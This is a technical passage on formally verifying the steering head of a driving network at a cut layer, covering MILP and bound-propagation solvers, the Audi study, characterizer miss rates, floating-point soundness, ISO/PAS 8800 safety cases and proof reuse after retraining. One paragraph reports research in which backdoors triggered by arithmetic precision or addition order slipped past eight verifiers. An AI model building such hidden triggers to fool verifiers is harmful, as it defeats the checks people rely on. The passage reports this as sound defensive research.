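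Rounding errors are harder to detect. MILP solvers calculate with a limited number of digits and accept small violations of their constraints. If a solver treats t = 0.00001 as zero and u is 100,000, a neuron that is supposed to be off can output 1. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that few verifiers account rigorously for rounding errors, and that using a MILP solver may compromise soundness. Small constants reduce the danger, as does proving the requirement with a margin, for example that y never falls to −0.45 when the requirement is −0.5. However, a margin chosen by judgement does not guarantee that the result is sound.

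A certificate gives stronger assurance. The hand proof above multiplies some constraints by positive numbers and adds them up until they contradict y ≤ −0.5. Such a combination exists for every infeasible set of linear inequalities, by the Farkas lemma. The verification tool Marabou can record one as a certificate for each case it rules out, and a separate program then checks the certificates. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that recording certificates worked with only some of the tool's features, and not with parallel solving.

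If the MILP is feasible, the solver returns a counterexample, which disproves the property for the region but may still be a false alarm for the network.

A time-out or crash leaves the query undecided. Even after a long search, the solver may not have reached a counterexample that exists. More time can help, since an exact method would eventually settle every query. Minimising y instead of searching for y ≤ −0.5 can also help, because a minimisation that runs out of time still gives a proven lower limit. If that limit is −0.3, "far left" is excluded even though the true minimum is unknown. However, minimising is often slower than checking a fixed threshold, as it was for the motion predictor with 60 neurons per layer.

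### Choosing a solver for the head

General MILP solvers, such as the commercial Gurobi or the free CBC, work well for a small head. They accept any linear constraint, so they can handle differences between neurons, a linear characterizer and several risk inequalities without special treatment. The public nn-dependability-kit calls CBC and other solvers through a connector called PuLP. Cheng and colleagues warn on the tool's page that the copy of CBC supplied with PuLP may crash on some problems.

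Reluplex, published in 2017, first satisfies the linear constraints while allowing ReLUs to be violated, then repairs the violated ones. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if repairs don't suffice. Tjeng and colleagues found their MILP verifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small digit classifiers, but that comparison is no longer a good guide to current tools. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but now uses a different central procedure, which adds up how far all the ReLUs are from their correct values and tries to reduce this total to zero, which would give a counterexample. It splits the ReLU that affects the total most.

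Marabou can also simplify the problem and tighten the limits, then pass the result to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues added this option because the two solvers tend to do well on different problems. If one cannot settle a head, trying the other takes little extra effort. Marabou also accepts extra linear constraints through its Python interface, which makes it convenient for regions with difference limits.

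Most of the fastest tools for large networks rely on bound propagation. α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, then combines the lines into a linear limit on the output. A graphics processor can compute this limit quickly. The tool adjusts the lines to tighten the limit. If the limit is still too loose, it splits ReLUs into cases and repeats the calculation for each case. For smaller networks, it passes its tight limits to a MILP solver.

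These tools mainly take a box as the input region. An engineer can get around this by adding n₂ − n₁ and n₁ + n₂ to the head as extra outputs and moving the constraints there. But the hand proof worked only because it combined several constraints. A method that checks each output condition separately would find that, somewhere in the box, y reaches −0.9, the sum reaches 2 and the difference falls below 0.2. Each condition can be met on its own, so the method would have to divide the box into smaller pieces. That is easy with two features, but by default Marabou divides the input ranges only when there are ten inputs or fewer, and most cut layers have many more.

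It makes sense to start with a MILP solver if the head has a few hundred ReLUs, and to switch to bound propagation if too many of them remain undecided. The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to which method to use. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, two networks each had around 300 undecided ReLUs, but the one with 48,064 ReLUs in total took 46 seconds per image and the one with 500 took 312 seconds.

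Some tools offer several modes with different guarantees. NNV, for instance, includes a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic result. Anyone who reports a result as a proof should record which mode produced it.

### The Audi study

The Audi study by Cheng and colleagues is the only published application of the complete procedure to an industrial steering network. Its standby network computes the next waypoint and orientation. The recordings from the A9 cover different weather conditions and lanes.

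The team built the region from the training data, as a box with difference limits in some cases. For the solver, they modified nn-dependability-kit to read TensorFlow models and translate the problem into a MILP. The public toolbox already had a suitable verification function, which Cheng and colleagues describe as taking the minimum and maximum of each input, the network, further linear constraints on the inputs, and a risk property. Their own demonstration used a much simpler network that picks the vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. The unwanted behaviour was choosing the ninth or tenth vehicle when the camera had detected only eight.

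For right-hand bends, the team excluded "far left" within the region but could not exclude "straight ahead". The "far left" proof shows that the procedure can work on a real network. It is unclear how strong the proof is, because the paper does not give the number and size of the layers, the position of the cut, the number of images, the accuracy of the characterizer, the thresholds for "far left" and "straight", or the solving times. With an extreme enough threshold, "far left" would be easy to exclude for almost any network. The team also writes that it could prove "some properties", but names only the "far left" one. The 2020 DATE conference version has the same evaluation and adds no numbers.

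A "not proved" result is ambiguous too, because the solver may have returned a counterexample or run out of time, and the paper doesn't say which. The team may be right to suspect the network itself, but they don't report an image of a right-hand bend on which it steers straight, so the suspicion is untested. In the example with five vectors, the head steers right on every recorded bend, but the proof ruling out "straight ahead" still fails because of one vector that may not belong to any image.

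The wording of the property may also have contributed. The paper's introduction describes roads that *strongly* bend to the right, but the reported properties refer only to a road "bending to the right". On a gentle motorway bend, a nearly straight waypoint is correct. In the five-vector example, if the characterizer accepted only tighter bends, with n₁ + n₂ ≥ 1.3, the lowest y would rise from 0 to 0.15, which is enough to exclude "straight ahead".

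### Finding out what a counterexample means

The first step with a counterexample is to run it through the real head and characterizer. If the output differs from what the solver reported, either the encoding is wrong or rounding has changed the result. The organisers of the verification competition routinely discard the outputs that the tools report and recompute them from the inputs.

If the counterexample survives, the engineer can compare it with the recorded feature vectors. The engineer should first divide each neuron's value by that neuron's recorded range, so that neurons with large values don't dominate the distance. In the example, the two ranges are similar enough to skip this step. The recorded vector closest to (0.1, 1.0) is 0.58 away, while no recorded vector is more than 0.42 from its nearest neighbour. The counterexample is therefore an outlier, which is explained by its two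 values differing by 0.9, when those in a recorded vector differ by at most 0.2. The point (0.4, 0.6) is only 0.1 from the recorded vector (0.4, 0.5), so an image could plausibly produce it. With real recordings, the nearest neighbour should come from a different drive, since consecutive frames are almost identical.

Solvers tend to return extreme vectors, because the solutions of linear programs lie at corners. There may also be more ordinary counterexamples. To find these, the engineer can keep all the constraints and ask for the violating vector closest to one recorded on a right-hand bend. If distance is the sum of the changes to all the neurons, this needs no further whole-number variables, as Tjeng and colleagues show for pixels. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), reaching "far left" over the box requires a total change of 0.5. Reaching "straight ahead" in the tighter region requires only 0.17,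 at about (0.43, 0.6), so that counterexample is more worrying.

The engineer then needs to find out whether any image produces such a vector. The easiest place to look is in the recordings, including drives that weren't used to build the region, starting with the images whose feature vectors are closest to the counterexample. If none matches, the engineer can take a recorded image of a right-hand bend and change its pixels step by step so that the encoder's output approaches the counterexample. The changes have to stay small or realistic, because otherwise the search tends to end in noise, as it often did for Xie and colleagues. A simulator or a new test drive on similar bends can also supply candidate images.

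What to do next depends on the outcome of this search:

| Finding | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic image of a right-hand bend leads to the unwanted output | The property is false | Correct the network and retrain it |
| An image matches, but the road doesn't bend right | The characterizer accepts too much | Improve the characterizer |
| No image found, vector far from all recordings | Probably a false alarm | Tighten the region |
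| No image found, vector close to recordings | Undecided | Collect more data, or cut earlier |

An image confirms the counterexample only if the network produces the unwanted output on that image, since an image with a feature vector close to the counterexample may still lead to correct steering. Failing to find an image that produces the unwanted output doesn't prove that none exists.

An engineer can legitimately tighten the region just to remove a counterexample, because the monitor will enforce the new constraint in the car. However, a tighter region raises the alarm rate. The solver also has to run again, since removing one counterexample often reveals another. After several rounds, the region may fit the recordings so closely that ordinary new images fall outside it.

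Before moving the cut to an earlier layer, the engineer can check with little computation whether the move would help. The engineer gives the solver the data region of the earlier layer, the layers between the two cuts, and a constraint that the output of those layers match the counterexample within a small tolerance. If the problem is infeasible, the earlier cut rules out the counterexample and its close neighbours, and the full proof is worth attempting there. If it is feasible, the earlier cut would still allow the counterexample or a vector close to it, and the engineer can work on the network or the data instead.

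## What a completed proof does and does not guarantee

When the solver finds no counterexample, it has proved that no feature vector in the data region S̃ makes the characterizer output "bends right" and the head output "far left". The proof covers only these lists of numbers, not images or roads, so an engineer needs further assumptions to turn it into a claim about the car.

### The full claim

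For the steering property, the complete claim is:

On every frame where the road bends right, either the monitor raises an alarm or the network does not suggest steering far to the left.

This holds if four conditions are met:

1. The head receives only the feature vector and any other inputs that the solver treated as variables.
2. The head and the characterizer in the solver match the code in the car, and the solver made no mistake.
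3. On every frame, the monitor checks the region that the solver searched, using the same feature vector that the head receives.
4. The characterizer accepts every right-hand bend that the car meets within its ODD.

Engineers can settle the first three by inspecting and testing software, but the fourth is a claim about how a trained classifier behaves on images nobody has seen yet. Even if all four hold, the overall claim does not establish what the car does after an alarm or whether "far left" covers every dangerous direction.

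Leaving out the encoder does not make the proof unsound. If the solver searches a sound region S, that region contains every output the encoder can produce, however badly the encoder was trained. Replacing S with the data region S̃ makes the proof conditional on the encoder's output lying in S̃, which the monitor checks on every frame. The car has no similar check on the characterizer. If the characterizer wrongly rejects an image of a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that frame and the car gives no warning.

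The abstract of the Audi study's first version claimed that the method analyses only the layers after the shared neurons "without losing soundness". That is correct for omitting the encoder, provided the characterizer misses no bends, but it was too strong for the whole workflow because the reported proof relies on recorded data and a trained characterizer. The revised abstract drops the phrase and more accurately describes "a novel assume-guarantee based verification approach", but it still doesn't mention that the guarantee is only as good as the characterizer.

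### What a missed bend costs

Cheng and colleagues sort frames into a table by whether the road bends right and whether the characterizer detects a right bend. Each entry is the probability that a random frame from the operational design domain (ODD) falls in that cell.

| | Characterizer outputs yes | Characterizer outputs no |
|---|---|---|
| Road bends right | α | γ |
| Road does not bend right | β | 1 − α − β − γ |

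Suppose the network suggests "far left" on a right-hand bend and the monitor raises no alarm. The feature vector then lies in S̃, and the output satisfies ψ. The proof rules out every such vector that the characterizer accepts, so the characterizer must have rejected this one. The frame is therefore a missed bend, and

P(right-hand bend, "far left", no alarm) ≤ γ.

The false positives, β, don't appear in this bound, since they only make a proof harder to find.

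If 5% of frames show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses 2% of those, γ is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The guarantee on the bends themselves is 98%. The higher figure of 1 − γ = 99.9% also counts the 95% of frames that show no right-hand bend and so couldn't have violated the property. Calculated the same way, the guarantee would be 95% for a characterizer that always outputs "no", even though such a characterizer makes the proof succeed for any network.

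An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate on bends, γ/(α + γ), which also transfers better from one road to another. On a mountain road that bends right in 40% of frames, the same 2% miss rate gives a γ of 0.8%.

The timing of the misses also matters. At 30 frames a second, a γ of 0.1% means 108 missed frames an hour. A controller that smooths its waypoints may barely react to scattered misses, but if all 108 are consecutive, the proof does not cover 3.6 seconds of driving. At 80 km/h that is 80 metres, which could be an entire bend.

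Cheng and colleagues also require that the network's output not satisfy ψ on any training image of a right-hand bend that the characterizer misses. The inequality above holds without this check, but an engineer who skipped it might certify a network already known to steer the wrong way.

### How many bends to test

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss on k independent bends is (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at

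k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 independent images of right-hand bends with no misses are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. One miss raises the requirement to roughly 4,750. Collecting 3,000 images takes about 167 hours of driving if there is one usable frame every ten seconds and 5% of those frames show a right-hand bend. Two frames ten seconds apart can still show the same long bend, so counting each bend once is safer.

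Bounding γ itself at 0.1% takes much less data, but it gives only the 98% guarantee again. It requires 3,000 independent frames of any kind without a missed bend, and only about 150 of them would show right-hand bends. Having no misses in 150 bends excludes only miss rates above about 2%.

The same 3,000 bends could also test the steering directly. If the network never outputs "far left" on them, the rate of such outputs on bends is below 0.1% with the same confidence, without training a characterizer or running a solver. Given the proof, the characterizer must have missed any bend where the network outputs "far left" without an alarm, so there can never be more of these dangerous outputs than misses. In purely statistical terms, the proof therefore adds nothing to a direct test on the same images.

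For bends that the characterizer accepts, the proof rules out "far left" everywhere in S̃, even for combinations of features that rarely occur. If the head had a fault that appeared on one recognised bend in a million, testing on 3,000 images would almost certainly miss it, but the solver would find it.

Even this depends on how the engineer obtained the characterizer. Suppose the characterizer outputs yes exactly when the head does not output "far left". Every network then passes the proof, because no vector can make the characterizer output yes and the head output "far left", and γ is just the rate at which the network steers far left on right-hand bends. An engineer could drift towards such a characterizer unintentionally by retraining it until the counterexamples disappear. The labels should therefore depend only on the road, and after any change prompted by the solver, the engineer should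 measure the miss rate again on drives not used in making the change.

### When the encoder misleads both

The characterizer and the head read the same feature vector, so one encoder error can make both outputs wrong while the proof remains valid, as in the earlier example of wheel tracks in snow. This weakness follows from how the method is built and is not an experimental finding of the Audi study. The misclassified plane that Mangal and colleagues found shows the same mechanism in an image classifier.

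It also means that nobody should multiply the two error rates as if they were independent. Suppose the network steers far left without an alarm on 0.1% of right-hand bends, and the characterizer misses 2% of those bends. If the errors were independent, they would occur together on 0.002% of bends. Under a valid proof, however, every unalarmed failure happens on a bend the characterizer missed, so the errors occur together on 0.1% of bends, or one in twenty of the missed bends.

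*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses "trusted base" to mean the part of a system on which its critical safety properties depend. Anything outside the trusted base can fail without compromising safety. In the cut-layer method, the encoder is part of the trusted base even though the proof does not cover it.

One response is to measure the miss rate separately for each difficult condition, such as night or heavy rain. To bound the miss rate at 0.1% in each of five conditions, with 95% confidence that all five bounds hold, an engineer can aim for 99% confidence in each. That takes about 4,600 bends per condition without a miss, or 23,000 in total, some of them in weather that seldom occurs. The results apply only to the conditions engineers thought to list.

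The specification network of Xie and colleagues is a second classifier that reads the pixels directly, so it does not depend on the shared encoder. An engineer can run it on recordings or in the car, without giving it to the solver, and investigate each frame where it recognises a right-hand bend that the characterizer rejects. If it missed 5% of bends, the characterizer missed 2%, and their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.1% of bends. Full independence is unlikely, even with different training data and architectures, because both networks receive the same camera image and a bend under snow is hard for either to recognise. Using the classifier in the car also requires running a second network on every frame and handling the false alarms that disagreements cause.

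A different sensor gives more independence. Jackson and colleagues propose a monitor that does no perception. The main controller submits a certificate containing sensor readings selected as evidence that its proposed action is safe. The sensors sign the readings so that the controller can't forge them, and the monitor only checks that the evidence supports the action. To show that the road ahead is clear, for example, the controller submits laser-scanner points, and the monitor checks that they are all beyond the stopping distance and too closely spaced for an obstacle of a certain size to fit between them.

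Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using falling confetti to simulate snow. When they made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor detected the gap in the points and rejected the certificate. The team verified the monitor's 32 lines of code by hand; the controller had 2,162 lines, including its libraries. They also built certificates for lane-following, including one that uses the laser scanner to check that the supposed lane lines lie on the ground, but had not verified that code.

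Applying the idea to a waypoint network would take extra work because such a network returns a direction without evidence for it. Another component would have to find the lane lines and assemble the certificate. Jackson and colleagues contrast their approach with end-to-end learning, since they assume a controller whose design someone can justify with a logical argument. A bug in assembling the certificate can also stop the car when the road is clear, which they concede is a problem if the intervention is itself risky. The map check mentioned earlier takes less work, but it fails at roadworks and wherever the position estimate is wrong.

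### Exact arithmetic and the code in the car

The solver's proof applies to real-number arithmetic, while the car computes with a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

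*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed code can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Even a proof computed with perfect precision would apply only to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the one running in the car.

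They demonstrated the gap by hiding small detector neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier. The detectors compute sums like the one above, and their results determine whether a backdoor changes the classification. One of these networks had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. The team then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks, including the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. All eight missed both the backdoor triggered by precision and the best hidden of the backdoors triggered by the order of addition.

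These networks were built to deceive, with weights in the millions. A manufacturer that trains its own head has less to fear from backdoors than an assessor who receives one from a supplier. For ordinary weights, a standard bound from numerical analysis limits the damage. If a neuron adds k products wᵢnᵢ in any order, the rounding error is at most

k·u / (1 − k·u) × Σ|wᵢnᵢ|,

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With 256 products whose absolute values add up to 20 metres, the error in a waypoint is at most 0.3 millimetres. In 16-bit arithmetic u is about 0.0005, and the same formula allows almost 3 metres. The actual error would normally be far smaller, but an engineer could no longer guarantee it this way.

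The solver can account for these rounding errors directly. For each weighted sum z, the engineer adds a variable e that can take any value within the rounding bound, and replaces z with z + e. The errors in one layer then carry through to the next automatically, and a head with a few layers has few of them. If the problem is still infeasible, the proof covers every order of addition.

Quantized code, which stores numbers as small integers to save time and memory, is in some ways easier to verify. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, and each rescaling step rounds by at most half a unit, which a variable like e can represent. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to practical soundness for this reason. However, the solver must receive the quantized weights, because a proof for the original weights is about a different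 network.

Cutting the network reduces the problem of rounding errors. The encoder's errors don't affect the proof, because the monitor and the head both work with whatever vector the deployed encoder produced. They can still change how the characterizer classifies an image, so the miss rate has to be measured with the deployed encoder, processing one image at a time if it does so in the car.

Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. If the head's operations run in a fixed, known order, a verifier that follows the same order with the same rounding rules is practically sound. They don't provide such a verifier. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming*, cited earlier, addresses a separate problem, errors inside the verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses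 the arithmetic the deployed network uses, but for robustness properties.

### One safe output and a safe drive

The proof covers each frame by itself. Suppose the network places every waypoint 20 metres ahead and one metre too far to the left. With an illustrative "far left" threshold of two metres, the property holds. But a car with 0.668 metres to spare on each side, the figure Ghalan and colleagues used, leaves its lane after about 13 metres if it drives straight at such a waypoint, which takes 0.6 seconds at 80 km/h. Conversely, one "far left" output among hundreds of correct ones violates the property but may do no harm.

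*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which concerns a network's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop verification, which treats the network as a controller and checks whether the resulting trajectory is safe. A closed-loop proof starts from a set of positions and speeds, computes every image the camera could record there, every command the network could give in response and every state the car could then reach, and repeats these steps. Computing the images is the difficult part because no formula gives the image for a given position.

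The usual substitute is a learned image generator joined to the controller, as in the taxiway benchmark described earlier. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), this is usually a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to imitate the camera, and established closed-loop methods can handle the combined network. *Action-Guided Reachability* reports that geometric camera models, an alternative, work well in structured settings such as lane keeping but poorly in less structured ones. It also finds that generators are designed to produce varied images from random inputs, whereas a proof needs a tight set of images for each position, and that the excess variation enters again at every step.

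In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the GAN with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will record, and give its internal variables a physical meaning. The world model reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. On an emergency-braking problem with a GAN simulating the camera, their verification procedure resolved every starting state, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% unresolved. With the world model, the procedure resolved over 80% of starting states in the colour version of the problem, which nobody had verified before.

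Braking in a lane is still much simpler than following a motorway, and the proof covers only generated images. The cut-layer proof, by contrast, applies to real camera images whose feature vectors lie in S̃, but only for one frame at a time.

A third approach separates seeing from driving. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, first bound how far the network's estimate can be from the true state, then compute which states the vehicle can reach given that error. A simplified example shows how this works. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and suppose that at each step the controller corrects 20% of the distance it perceives. If perception is off by at most η and wind or road slope pushes the car by at most 0.05 metres per step, the largest possible distance r changes according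 to

r(next) = 0.8·r + 0.2·η + 0.05.

If η = 0.3 and the car starts within half a metre of the centre, r never exceeds 0.55 metres, so the car stays in its lane. If η = 0.5, r approaches 0.75 metres and the proof fails.

The guarantee therefore depends on η, which is hard to bound. Wang and colleagues assume that the network is perfectly accurate on undisturbed images and bound only the additional error from a disturbance. A bound for all images at once is much harder to compute, and they note that existing methods for it handle only small, simple networks. Of their two separate case studies, one bounds the output of a small network that tells odd from even handwritten digits, and the other studies a controller under an assumed error.

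A cut-layer proof could in principle supply η if an engineer trained one characterizer for each narrow range of curvature and proved limits on the waypoint for each range. The published result falls far short of this. In the earlier example of a bend with a 500-metre radius, excluding "far left" keeps the waypoint within 2.4 metres of the correct one, but only on one side. Excluding "straight ahead" would have come closer to supplying η, but the Audi team could not prove that property.

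For now, evidence about whole trajectories will come mostly from simulation and test drives. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that ISO, the international standards organisation, has published a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy enough to help evaluate automated driving.

### The proof in a safety case

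A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. For learned components in production cars, the main reference is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a weight. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a network that steers left on a right-hand bend even though the computer running it has no fault.

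The specification sets no pass mark for a neural network. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast, so the specification gives principles for building a separate argument for each project. It also does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer can therefore offer a cut-layer proof as evidence, but has to argue that it is relevant. The table suggests where the parts of the proof would fit.

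| Step in the argument | Evidence | Place in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| The head never outputs "far left" for accepted vectors in S̃ | Solver result | Verification and validation (clause 12) |
| The solver and the translation are reliable | Certificates, tests of the encoding | Confidence in software tools (clause 15) |
| The characterizer recognises right-hand bends | Misses on held-out drives, by condition | Data (clause 11), verification and validation (clause 12) |
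| The car notices unfamiliar vectors and responds safely | Monitor tests, vehicle tests | Measures during operation (clause 14) |
| Excluding "far left" removes a relevant hazard | Hazard analysis | Outside its scope, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

Only the first row is a mathematical proof, and the argument is no stronger than its weakest row, which in most projects will be the third. An assessor who sees "formally verified" at the top of such an argument should examine the third row before the solver's output.

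ISO marked the standard for revision in February 2026. In March it dropped a plan to issue the general requirements as another publicly available specification, a less formal type of document, and now plans a full International Standard instead. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will contain the vocabulary, and Part 2 the general requirements. The German standards body DIN also lists two technical reports begun in June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which may give engineers more concrete guidance on evidence of this kind.

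China is leading a separate international project with a more quantitative aim. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CRI, Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute gives a target of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. With γ at 0.1% and 30 frames a second, 10,000 hours contain about 1.08 million missed bend frames. Even if the steering network were allotted the whole failure rate, meeting the target would require that at most about one in a million of those frames lead to an incident. The proof does not limit what the network does in any of them, so the evidence for such a rate would have to come from the rest of the safety case.

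## Retraining the network and renewing the proof

A cut-layer proof applies to one head, one characterizer and one data region. Manufacturers may change all three when they find new situations on the road, and a solver can take hours to repeat a proof from scratch. How much of the old work an engineer can keep depends mainly on whether the encoder has changed.

### What each change invalidates

The solver has shown that no vector in the data region S̃ satisfies both h(n) = 1 and ψ. This stays true if the engineer shrinks the region, adds an inequality to ψ or makes the characterizer accept fewer vectors, because these changes only remove vectors from a search that found nothing. (After a change to the characterizer, the engineer still has to measure its miss rate again.) Other changes require more work:

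| Change | Data region | Characterizer | Solver result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road data outside the region | Enlarge | Test on the new data | Check the enlarged region |
| New head weights | Keep | Keep | Check the new head |
| New characterizer | Keep | Measure the miss rate | Check again |
| New encoder weights | Rebuild | Retrain and test | Prove again from the start |

Sometimes the old proof still covers the enlarged region. The hand proof for the five recorded vectors used the characterizer's condition and the upper limit on n₂ − n₁, but not the limits on n₁ and n₂ themselves. If a new recording added the vector (1.1, 1.0), the box would grow and the proof would still hold. For a larger head, a certificate records which constraints the proof used, but the engineer also has to confirm that the constants l and u are still valid limits. Searching a wider region than the monitor enforces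 can also help, because later enlargements within the searched region then need no new proof.

New encoder weights change what the features mean. A neuron whose value used to depend on the left lane marking may depend on something else after retraining. Its old limits are then useless, and the characterizer applies its weights to the wrong quantities. The engineer has to run all the recordings through the new encoder, build a new region, train and test a new characterizer, and prove the property again.

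The old solver result would still apply if the engineer retrained only the encoder and left the head, the characterizer and the region unchanged, because the solver never used the encoder. The miss rate and the alarm rate would need new measurements, and both could be much worse. This exception will seldom help, because ordinary retraining also changes the head.

Freezing the encoder and retraining only the head avoids most of this work. The encoder's batch normalization has to stay in evaluation mode during retraining, or the features will shift even though the weights don't change. Freezing also limits what retraining can repair. If the encoder produces the same features for a snow-covered right-hand bend as for an ordinary left-hand bend, no new head can produce different steering outputs for the two.

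### Reusing old bounds for a larger region

Some verification methods compute a bound for each layer on the way to the output (B₁, B₂ and so on). Every vector in the data region leads to values inside B₁, all values inside B₁ lead to values inside B₂, and the last bound contains only safe outputs. Any values inside B₂ therefore lead to a safe output, whichever vector produced them. Cheng and Yan use this to shorten the check after the data region is enlarged. If every vector in the enlarged region leads to values inside B₂, the rest of the old proof still holds.

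Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

p = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂),  q = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁),  s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and a neuron in the second layer computes v = ReLU(2p + 2q − s). Interval arithmetic finds that p and q are at most 3 and that s is at least 0, so v is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. The old proof stored this bound.

New data raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1. Interval arithmetic now gives at most 3.1 for p and q and 12.4 for v, which exceeds the stored 12, so this bound is too loose to justify reuse. A tighter bound is possible because p and q can't both be large. For p to be positive, x₁ must exceed 2x₂, and for q to be positive, x₂ must exceed 2x₁. Both can hold only if both inputs are negative, and then p + q = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 2, so v is at most 4. Otherwise at least one of p and q is zero, and v is at most 2 ×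 3.1 = 6.2, which it reaches at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. An exact solver finds the same maximum. Since 6.2 is below 12, the property also holds for the enlarged region.

The old bound was well above the true maximum, which was 6 before the enlargement. Cheng and Yan check two layers together because interval methods tend to lose precision after two nonlinear layers, and an exact method can recover it. If the values don't fall within B₂, the engineer computes wider bounds for the first layers and tests at each later layer whether the values are back inside an old bound.

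Cheng and Yan's property has no characterizer, but adding one is straightforward. The solver only has to show that every vector in the enlarged region with h(n) = 1 lands inside the stored bound. It is harder to get suitable bounds, because an exact MILP proof doesn't produce them by itself. It shows that the region contains no counterexample, but not that everything inside a box at a later layer is safe. An engineer who expects updates could split the original proof in two by choosing a box at a middle layer of the head, then proving that all accepted vectors land in it and that everything in it leads to an allowed output. If the second proof fails for every box large enough to contain all accepted vectors, the proof can't be reused this way.

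A cruder check needs only a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that the output never changes by more than ℓ times the change in the input. Suppose ℓ = 100, the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, and the safe outputs run from −10 to 10. If every new vector is within 0.02 of the old region, the outputs can move by at most 2, so they stay between −1 and 10 and the property holds. In Cheng and Yan's example, the 0.02 comes from widening two inputs by 0.01 each and rounding up. Widening 100 features by 0.01 each would give a distance of 0.1, so the outputs could move by up to 10 and the check would fail. For a typical cut layer, this method will work only if the enlargement is tiny or the safety margin is large.

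### Checking changed weights layer by layer

After retraining, the old bounds may still be valid for the new head, but the engineer has to check every layer. The new first layer must map the region into B₁, the new second layer must map B₁ into B₂, and so on, until the last layer maps the last stored bound into the safe outputs. If all the checks succeed, the new head is safe. Each check involves only one layer and doesn't depend on the results of the others, so the checks can run in parallel on different machines.

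Suppose retraining changes the second layer of the example to v = ReLU(2.05p + 1.98q − s), while the inputs again lie between −1 and 1. The stored bounds allow p = q = 3 and s = 0, so the single-layer check finds a maximum of 12.09 and fails. Checking both layers together gives a maximum of 5.94, because the solver then takes into account that p and q depend on the same inputs. Cheng and Yan let the engineer skip some stored bounds in this way. For a six-layer network, keeping only B₂ and B₄ gives three checks of two layers each. These take longer than single-layer checks but succeed more often.

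Even a small update can break bounds that have no slack. Retraining will raise the maximum value of some neurons and lower that of others, so in a layer with a hundred neurons at least one is almost certain to exceed its old bound. It therefore makes sense to store wider bounds than necessary, as long as the later layers still produce safe outputs.

When one layer's check fails, the engineer can widen that layer's bound and compute its effect on the later layers. If the values fall back inside an old bound a few layers later, the proof is complete again. If they never do, the solver must check whether the added part of the bound can lead to an unsafe output. In the worst case, the problem starts in the first layer and the whole head needs a new proof.

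In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied where stored bounds are most useful. They verified many disturbances of one image on the same network, without retraining it, and counted how often the values at some layer fell inside a bound that had already led to a proof. Bounds at later layers fitted more often but save less work, because fewer layers remain. For example, in a seven-layer network whose layers all take equally long, a bound at layer 2 that fits 40% of the time saves at most 0.4 × 5/7, or 29%, of the work, while one at layer 5 that fits 90% of the time saves at most 0.9 × 2/7, or 26%.

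The choice of layer can decide whether reuse works. On one digit classifier, at the layers earlier work recommended, stored bounds fitted in 0.5% of cases and reuse made verification slower. When FastCert, the team's tool, chose the layers after a short trial, the rate rose to 88.7% and verification was 1.17 times as fast as without reuse. Across all 48 configurations, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier fixed choice. Where bounds seldom fitted, the fixed choice slowed verification by up to 14%. These figures come from tests with up to 75,000 quick queries per image, whereas a steering head needs a few slow ones, so the speedups may not carry over. A short trial before relying on stored bounds still seems worthwhile.

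### The model-vehicle study

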